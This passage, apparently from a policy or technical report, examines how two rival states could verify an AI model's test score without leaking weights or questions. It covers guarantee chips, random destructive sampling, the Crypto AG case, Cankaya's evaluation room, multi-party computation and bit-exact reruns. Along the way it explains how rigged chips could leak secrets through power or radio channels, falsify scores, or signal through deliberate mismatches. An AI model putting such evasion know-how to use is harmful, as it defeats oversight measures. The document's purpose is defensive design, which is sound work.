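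Baker and colleagues propose separating the verification hardware from the AI chip. If one chip does both jobs, every security improvement may delay a commercial product. A separate chip can be slow, simple and old, and its development doesn't depend on Nvidia's schedule.

### Agreeing on a design

The two states would still have to agree on what goes in the enclosure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adapting an existing design, starting a new one together, or combining parts from each side.

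Aarne and Petrie are wary of commercial designs, because companies hurry to release chips and plan for weaker attackers than a state. Open designs such as OpenTitan avoid some of these problems, but a published design can still contain a deliberate flaw. Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers, was public, and many cryptographers suspect that the NSA weakened it on purpose. It contained constants that nobody had properly explained, and whoever chose them could have done so in a way that let them predict the output. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have engineers from both sides justify every choice in a new design, so that an unexplained constant would stand out. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because it is much harder to prove anything about physical defences than about code.

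If the two sides can't work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A compromised processor would have access to the secrets but couldn't send them out, because the other one wouldn't produce the same output. The two processors would still share one GPU, and both states would have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that part with several nested enclosures from different makers.

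Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure should make it easier to inspect. The parties could choose at random among many equivalent configurations, so the manufacturer wouldn't know which part of the chip to sabotage.

### Testing some chips to destruction

Inspectors then have to check that the factory built what the two sides agreed on. The most thorough test destroys the chip, so they can test only a sample. Suppose a cheat has altered a share p of a large batch and the inspectors pick n chips at random. Each pick misses the altered chips with probability 1 − p, so

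P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, then 300 tests find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time.

That figure assumes that the test recognises every altered chip. If it recognises only a share d of them, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If d is 10%, the same 300 tests detect tampering only 26% of the time. If d is zero, they never detect it, even if the cheat has altered every chip in the batch. A backdoor in the agreed design would escape the tests this way, and swapping look-alike cells might too.

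Sampling is also weak against a cheat who alters very few chips. Testing 300 chips from a batch of 10,000 gives a 3% chance of finding a single altered one. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, but a 0.1% chance if there is only one.

But one altered chip is useful only if it ends up in the test machine. If the parties draw eight GPUs at random from 10,000, there is a 0.08% chance that they will pick it. To have an even chance of getting at least one altered chip into the machine, the cheat would have to alter about 8% of the batch, and testing 50 chips would then find one about 99% of the time. A fair draw therefore matters more than a large sample. Aarne and Petrie would also send chips to testing facilities at random, have someone other than the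 manufacturer test them, and keep a representative of each bloc at the factory, so the cheat would have to defeat several measures at once.

Small chips are much quicker to inspect. One microscope would need about 175 years to image 50 chips the size of an H100 at the speed the German and Belgian team achieved on a 28 nm chip. A guarantee processor of 20 square millimetres would take about a month, so one microscope could image 50 of them in a little over four years, and ten microscopes could do it in five months. Two governments could realistically check a small open chip this way but would struggle to check the GPU beside it.

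### Which countries could make it

Taiwan and South Korea are the main places outside the United States and China where a company could manufacture a GPU to compete with Nvidia's. Japan's Rapidus plans to start mass production of advanced chips in 2027. Intel has an advanced factory in Ireland, but Intel is an American company.

None of these places is neutral in a dispute between Washington and Beijing. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. South Korea and Japan host American troops. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, so Beijing could pressure them too.

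Chip factories everywhere depend on equipment from a few countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it makes their light sources in California. Other equipment suppliers include the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. A useful backdoor would be very hard to plant through a printing machine, because the machine reproduces whatever pattern the factory gives it. The bigger danger is that a government cuts off the supply. In 2020 the United States required foreign factories to get a licence before using American equipment to make chips designed by Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers.

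China has used similar leverage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. A third-country maker that relied on either rival for packaging could have its supply cut off in the same way while a treaty was in force.

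A small root of trust is much easier to make than a GPU. Germany, France, Israel, Japan and Singapore all have factories that could produce one on an older process. The design tools don't have to be American, either. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich presented Basilisk, a RISC-V chip that can run Linux, designed with open-source tools for a 130-nanometre process at IHP, a public research institute in Germany. Such a chip is far too slow to run a large model, but it could check signatures and control what leaves an enclosure. Its large features would also make it easier to inspect. A third country could plausibly supply the guarantee processor, but the accelerator would still come from a company that one of the rivals has reason to distrust.

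### A mutually trusted data centre

A third country could also host the machine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what runs inside it, possibly a new one in a neutral country. It would mainly repeat parts of a training run to check whether the developer had described it truthfully, but it could also host evaluations. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that development would take 1 to 6 years.

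Scher and Thiergart worry most about the hardware. Both sides would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had put a weakness into the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite OpenTitan as a limited precedent for a processor both sides could trust, but it is far slower than AI hardware. They also leave open the possibility that several layers of ordinary security would be enough even with insecure chips. The staff could live on site with little outside contact, and the building could limit how much information leaves it.

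Isolation would make it hard for a rigged GPU to leak the weights, as with a Chinese chip in a shielded American room. Isolation alone doesn't protect the score, because the GPU can falsify it without communicating with anyone. But repeating the test on another maker's machine adds much less risk to the weights if both machines stay isolated and neither leaves the sealed building afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart see another advantage in putting inspectors inside a secure building. Good evaluators may want to fine-tune a model or change their questions as they learn more, which is difficult when both governments have approved a fixed program in advance. Inspectors could have more freedom to do this, but they would also learn more secrets, so the rules on their contact with home would have to be stricter.

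Putthe enclave in a neutral country won't keep spies away. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported finding spying software at venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme, and Swiss prosecutors seized computer equipment in Geneva. The host country would also control the land, the power supply and the police outside, so both rivals would need their own guards in the building.

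### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, is the best available test of how far buyers can trust a neutral supplier. The two agencies hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, and its Swiss identity helped sell them. NSA specialists helped design cipher algorithms that looked sound but that the NSA could break. The Washington Post revealed the full story with German and Swiss broadcasters, drawing on an internal CIA history.

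The arrangement continued despite several warnings. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who apparently knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for about nine months. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the machines had been rigged. German intelligence left in the early 1990s, but the CIA owned the company until 2018, and many governments kept buying its machines.

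Swiss neutrality didn't protect Crypto AG's customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported machines with weak encryption. The service later used that knowledge for its own work and kept it from most of the government. A treaty that relied on a neutral country to police its own chipmaker would have failed in this case, because the officials who knew had a reason to keep quiet.

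Crypto AG deceived governments that took its Swiss nationality as a guarantee. The Soviet Union and China, whose position most resembled that of the rivals in an enclave agreement, never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West. Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of a Swiss or Singaporean chip today.

The case against a third-country maker is weaker if the design is public. Crypto AG kept its algorithms secret, so its customers couldn't ask outside cryptographers to study them, whereas anyone can read OpenTitan's code. But public code doesn't reveal who owns the factory or what the factory adds. Both rivals should therefore audit the maker's ownership and use the same inspectors and random tests in a Swiss factory as in an American or Chinese one.

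## Designs in which each side trusts only its own device

In the last of the five candidates, each state brings a device that it built itself and accepts a score only if that device confirms it, so the two states don't need to find a neutral chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The draft presents Cankaya's current best idea and was published to invite corrections. Nobody has built the system it describes.

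The draft addresses how to monitor whole data centres, a bigger problem than the worked case. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other state. That state later picks some hashes at random, and the data centre's owner has to bring the original data behind them into a guarded evaluation room, which serves the same purpose as an enclave. Computers in the room rerun the work and check it against the rules.

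### The evaluation room

With a few changes, the worked case could run in such a room as follows:

1. The company sends in its weights and the institute its questions, over optical fibres that carry data one way. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. Splitters copy the light, so every computer in the room gets the same data.
2. Each state supplies a small computer that it trusts, which Cankaya calls an instructor. It does only simple jobs, such as comparing bits and managing memory, so its owner can check its logic mathematically. Cankaya wants at least three separate systems, with the third trusted by a third party.
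3. Each instructor gives the heavy work to ordinary AI accelerators, which nobody has to trust.
4. The systems compare their scores. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
5. If they agree, the score leaves through a filter, and both governments see the same output.

In step 3, the instructor never sends an accelerator the expected answer. When a data centre's owner has claimed that its model gave a certain answer, a rigged accelerator that had received that answer could simply repeat it. The worked case has no earlier claim, but the accelerators must still not receive each other's answers.

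The filter in step 5 removes signals hidden in the light itself, such as in its colour or timing. It turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and can hold each message for a random time before sending it on. In Cankaya's design, the owner of the secrets runs the filter, and the other side gets a copy of the output so it can check that nobody changed the message. The worked case needs two filters because both sides have secrets. The American computer will have read the Chinese questions, so the institute needs its own filter on anything that computer sends.

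The optical parts are the only components that both sides have to trust. A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope or swap at short notice and take to a laboratory. The equipment at the ends of the fibre is more complex, because turning light into bits takes a sophisticated signal processor, but it can belong to one side while the other monitors its output.

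No step relies on an attestation report, so a certificate issued under compulsion or a stolen Intel key would not help a cheater. The institute trusts its instructor because Chinese engineers built it and Chinese guards have watched it since.

### What a second chip buys

A second machine protects the score but puts the secrets at more risk, as the worked case showed. If two chips each run the whole test and independently betray their user with probability 0.3, the risk of a false score is at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while the chance that a dishonest chip sees the secrets is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. For n chips that each betray with probability p,

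risk of a false score ≤ pⁿ

risk that a dishonest chip sees the secret = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three chips, the figures are 0.027 and 0.657. The second is also the chance that at least one dishonest chip can block an honest score by disagreeing. If any two of the three chips could release a score, the risk of blocking would fall to 0.216, but the risk of a false score would rise to as much as 0.216.

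Multi-party computation reduces the risk to secrecy by giving neither chip the whole secret. For each weight w, the company picks a random number w₁, sends it to one chip and sends w₂ = w − w₁ to the other. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, so each share looks like random noise on its own. The institute splits each number q in its questions in the same way. To add two secrets, each chip adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder:

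wq = (w₁ + w₂)(q₁ + q₂) = w₁q₁ + w₁q₂ + w₂q₁ + w₂q₂

The two middle terms combine numbers that different chips hold. The chips get around this with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, none of which either chip knows in full. They show each other only d = w − a and e = q − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. Each chip can then work out its share of

wq = c + db + ea + de

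The secret now leaks only if both chips are compromised, which brings the risk of a leak back to 0.09. Extra checks that detect when a chip departs from the procedure keep the risk of a false score at 0.09 too.

This method requires a great deal of extra computing. Multiplying two secrets uses up fresh random numbers, and even finding the larger of two numbers can take several rounds of messages between the chips. A model with a trillion parameters may need about a trillion multiplications for every word. If the method made the test 1,000 times slower, an hour's work would take about six weeks.

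Cankaya considers another cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, as a possible later replacement for the room. The company would run the model and prove that the answers came from the weights it had committed to, without showing the weights. One existing system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so 500 such proofs for a trillion-parameter model might take about 41 GPU-days, if the trend holds that far. Two governments could supply that much computing time. But the company would have to read the questions to run them, so the method protects only the company's secrets.

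The figure of 0.3 and the assumption that the chips are independent are both invented. Two chips from the same factory could share a trojan, and two chips running the same code could share a bug. Each state would also see the risk differently, trusting its own chip almost completely and assuming that the other side's was hostile. The last two rows of the table show the result from either state's point of view.

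| Arrangement | Risk of a false score | Risk that a dishonest chip sees the secret |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two chips, each with full copies | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Three chips, each with full copies | 0.027 | 0.657 |
| Two chips, secrets split between them | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Own chip trusted, other side's hostile, full copies | 0 | 1 |
| Own chip trusted, other side's hostile, secrets split | 0 | 0 |

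In the evaluation room, shown in the fifth row, neither state can be tricked into accepting a false score. But each has to give its secret to a chip it assumes is hostile, so only the room's walls keep the secret from getting out.

### Keeping the secrets in the room

In the worked example, a Chinese computer inside an American building holds the unencrypted weights of an American model. An American computer in the same room holds the Chinese questions. The American company controls everything outside the room. The Chinese institute has the harder task, because it has to stop signals from reaching the next room, while the company has to stop them from reaching China.

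Neither computer has an ordinary connection to the outside, so a hostile one would have to signal in some other way, for example by varying its power use or giving off radio waves. Cankaya expects radio and power lines to carry the most. The capacity of such a channel depends on its bandwidth B and on the strength of the signal S compared with the noise N:

bits per second = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Shielding and filters weaken the signal, and a jammer adds noise, but none of these brings the channel's capacity to zero. A channel 1 megahertz wide can still carry about 1,440 bits per second when the noise is 1,000 times stronger than the signal.

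Cankaya thinks that holding hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. For an ordinary monitored data centre, that may be enough to make secret work there pointless. The evaluation room needs a stricter limit, because there even a few bits can matter. At 1,000 bits per second:

- a trillion weights at 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leak
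- 500 questions of 500 characters each, compressed to 2 bits per character, would take about eight minutes
- a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second.

A room that protects the weights very well could still leak the questions during a single test. The company can make a leaked key useless by bringing in the encrypted weights on a drive that never leaves the room.

Power filters good enough for secret government work are expensive and mostly assembled by hand, which is a problem for a whole data centre but not for the three racks that Cankaya thinks the room might need. The draft leaves open how to supply the power. For a short test, batteries could replace the power line. An eight-GPU server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a battery the size of an electric car's could run one for several hours.

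Comparing the scores itself leaks a little information, because a hostile computer can deliberately report a wrong score and use the failed test to send one bit to people outside. The parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

### Why the runs must match exactly

Comparing scores works only if computers that nobody has tampered with always get the same score, and often they don't. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPUs add the same numbers in different orders. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change completely. One computer might report 212 and another 213 even though neither side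 cheated.

If the parties accepted scores that were only close, a cheat could move the score within the permitted margin. Exact matching is better, and it now looks more achievable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) studied two common programs for running language models and found that their rounding is deterministic. The same set-up produces the same bits, provided the software avoids operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. To repeat a run exactly, the parties need a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the GPU handled at once, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment.

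The second finding matters more to rival states. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs without using one. The Chinese institute could therefore let Nvidia chips do the fast work and check them on Chinese processors. Without such a check, if both instructors use Nvidia accelerators and the company has hidden a trigger for a trojan among the weights, both sets of accelerators could produce the same false answers, and the instructors would agree on a false score. Withholding the expected answer would not prevent this.

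An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running it, so repeating an hour's test on comparable hardware would take more than a year. But the institute could repeat just ten questions, picked at random after the run, in about eight days. Lowering the score from 212 to 40 means spoiling 172 answers, so the ten would have about a 99% chance of including a spoiled one. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated the emulator on a model with 4 billion parameters, and hasn't optimised it for speed.

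Where exact matching fails, the parties could at least measure how much a cheat could hide. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another design that requires neither party to trust the other's hardware, has the model's owner show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. In the usual measure, a word that the computation predicted with probability P has room for

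−log₂ P bits

of hidden information. That is 1 bit per word if P is 0.5, but only about 15 bits per thousand words if P is 0.99. With an exact rerun P is 1, and there is no room at all.

### Six layers instead of one room

Baker and colleagues deal with distrust by combining six layers of evidence: security features in the AI chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer should eventually be able to check an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 98%.

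These chances are hypothetical. The team expects that it will be possible to evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially, and is unsure how reliable the three human layers would be. The scheme is also meant for agreements about thousands of chips running for months, where missing a small amount of hidden work may not matter. Leaked weights can't be made secret again, so the layers do more for confidence in an enclave's score than for its secrecy. Some layers could harm secrecy, because each added tap or sensor is another device that might be used to spy.

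The human layers provide evidence about the maker, which no inspection of a finished chip can. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A government that ordered a trojan would have to keep all of them quiet. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to issuing a false certificate, which a few people could sign quickly.

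Staff could also reveal whether the company deploys the same model it brought to the test, which no enclave can establish. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a substitution might be hard to keep secret. That protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the staff's work.

For the technical layers, the team proposes "trusted clusters", which resemble Cankaya's room but have only one set of computers. The state doing the checking supplies and runs the machines. The owner of the secrets controls the space around the machines, blocks wires and radio waves, and searches everyone who leaves. In the worked case, Chinese staff would run Chinese-supplied machines inside an American perimeter. This is simpler, and no American computer would hold the questions. But the company couldn't confirm the score, so it couldn't disprove a false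 score of 480. The American computer in Cankaya's room gives the institute less secrecy but protects the company against a false accusation.

### What people have built

Most of the enclave exists only as separate parts, many of them early prototypes. The closest model for the checking device is TrustGuard, a research project in which a small, separate chip rechecks a processor's calculations before letting any output leave. According to Cankaya's summary, its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. However, TrustGuard requires everyone to trust that one chip, whereas the enclave needs several chips that check each other.

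The network devices have a detailed design but no working model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic in which a sender could hide a message. Some of those parts must be filled with random numbers, and a state that chose the numbers itself could hide a message in them. Each state's device therefore picks a number and publishes a hash of it, and the devices reveal their numbers only after both hashes are published. The final random number depends on both, and neither state can change its own after seeing the other's. An enclave could use the same method to choose the random number in its signature, where a malicious chip could otherwise hide a key. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers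 could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping data-centre cables and begun experiments on proving that a computer has erased its memory. Such a proof would be useful in the worked case, which ends with an erasure that nobody can observe. In the test, the inspector fills the whole memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A computer that had kept the weights would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer. Cankaya estimates that checking a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives. Keeping or destroying the hardware afterwards would still be wise, because a drive can have spare capacity that the test doesn't reach.

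Nobody has reported assembling a complete room and letting experts attack it. Cankaya says the threat model needs the most work, and the draft doesn't settle how to install the computers securely or who supplies the device that feeds data into the splitters. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour a data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states can't yet check compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. The longer timeline seems more realistic, because governments would want to attack a finished system for a while before they trusted it. However, a single room for a few tests a year should take less time than equipment for every data centre.

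### Hidden data centres and disputed results

These designs can't reveal a data centre that a state hasn't declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out, as does the working draft. Undetected sites would defeat a treaty that limits all large-scale AI work, because a state could do the forbidden work there. They matter less in the worked case, where the only question is how one model performs on one test. Even then, inspections, chip records or intelligence have to confirm that the company deploys the model it brought for testing.

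A mismatch between the computers may be harder to handle because, as Cankaya points out, it doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, but if they excuse them all, cheats will learn to make their attacks look like faults. Cankaya suggests testing extensively beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating the rest. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, such as asking for clarification, closer inspection, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties.

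The enclave makes this problem worse because each computer has the score before anyone outside sees it. If the true score is 480, the American computer could report 479 to block the release, and the Americans could blame a fault. The Chinese computer could do the same if the score was low enough to clear a model Beijing wanted to restrict. A third computer would show which of the two had reported a different score, but not why, and the losing side could accuse the third country of helping its rival. Running the test again would resolve an honest fault. If the same computer disagreed three times in a row, the other side would have good reason to suspect cheating, but it still wouldn't have a score.
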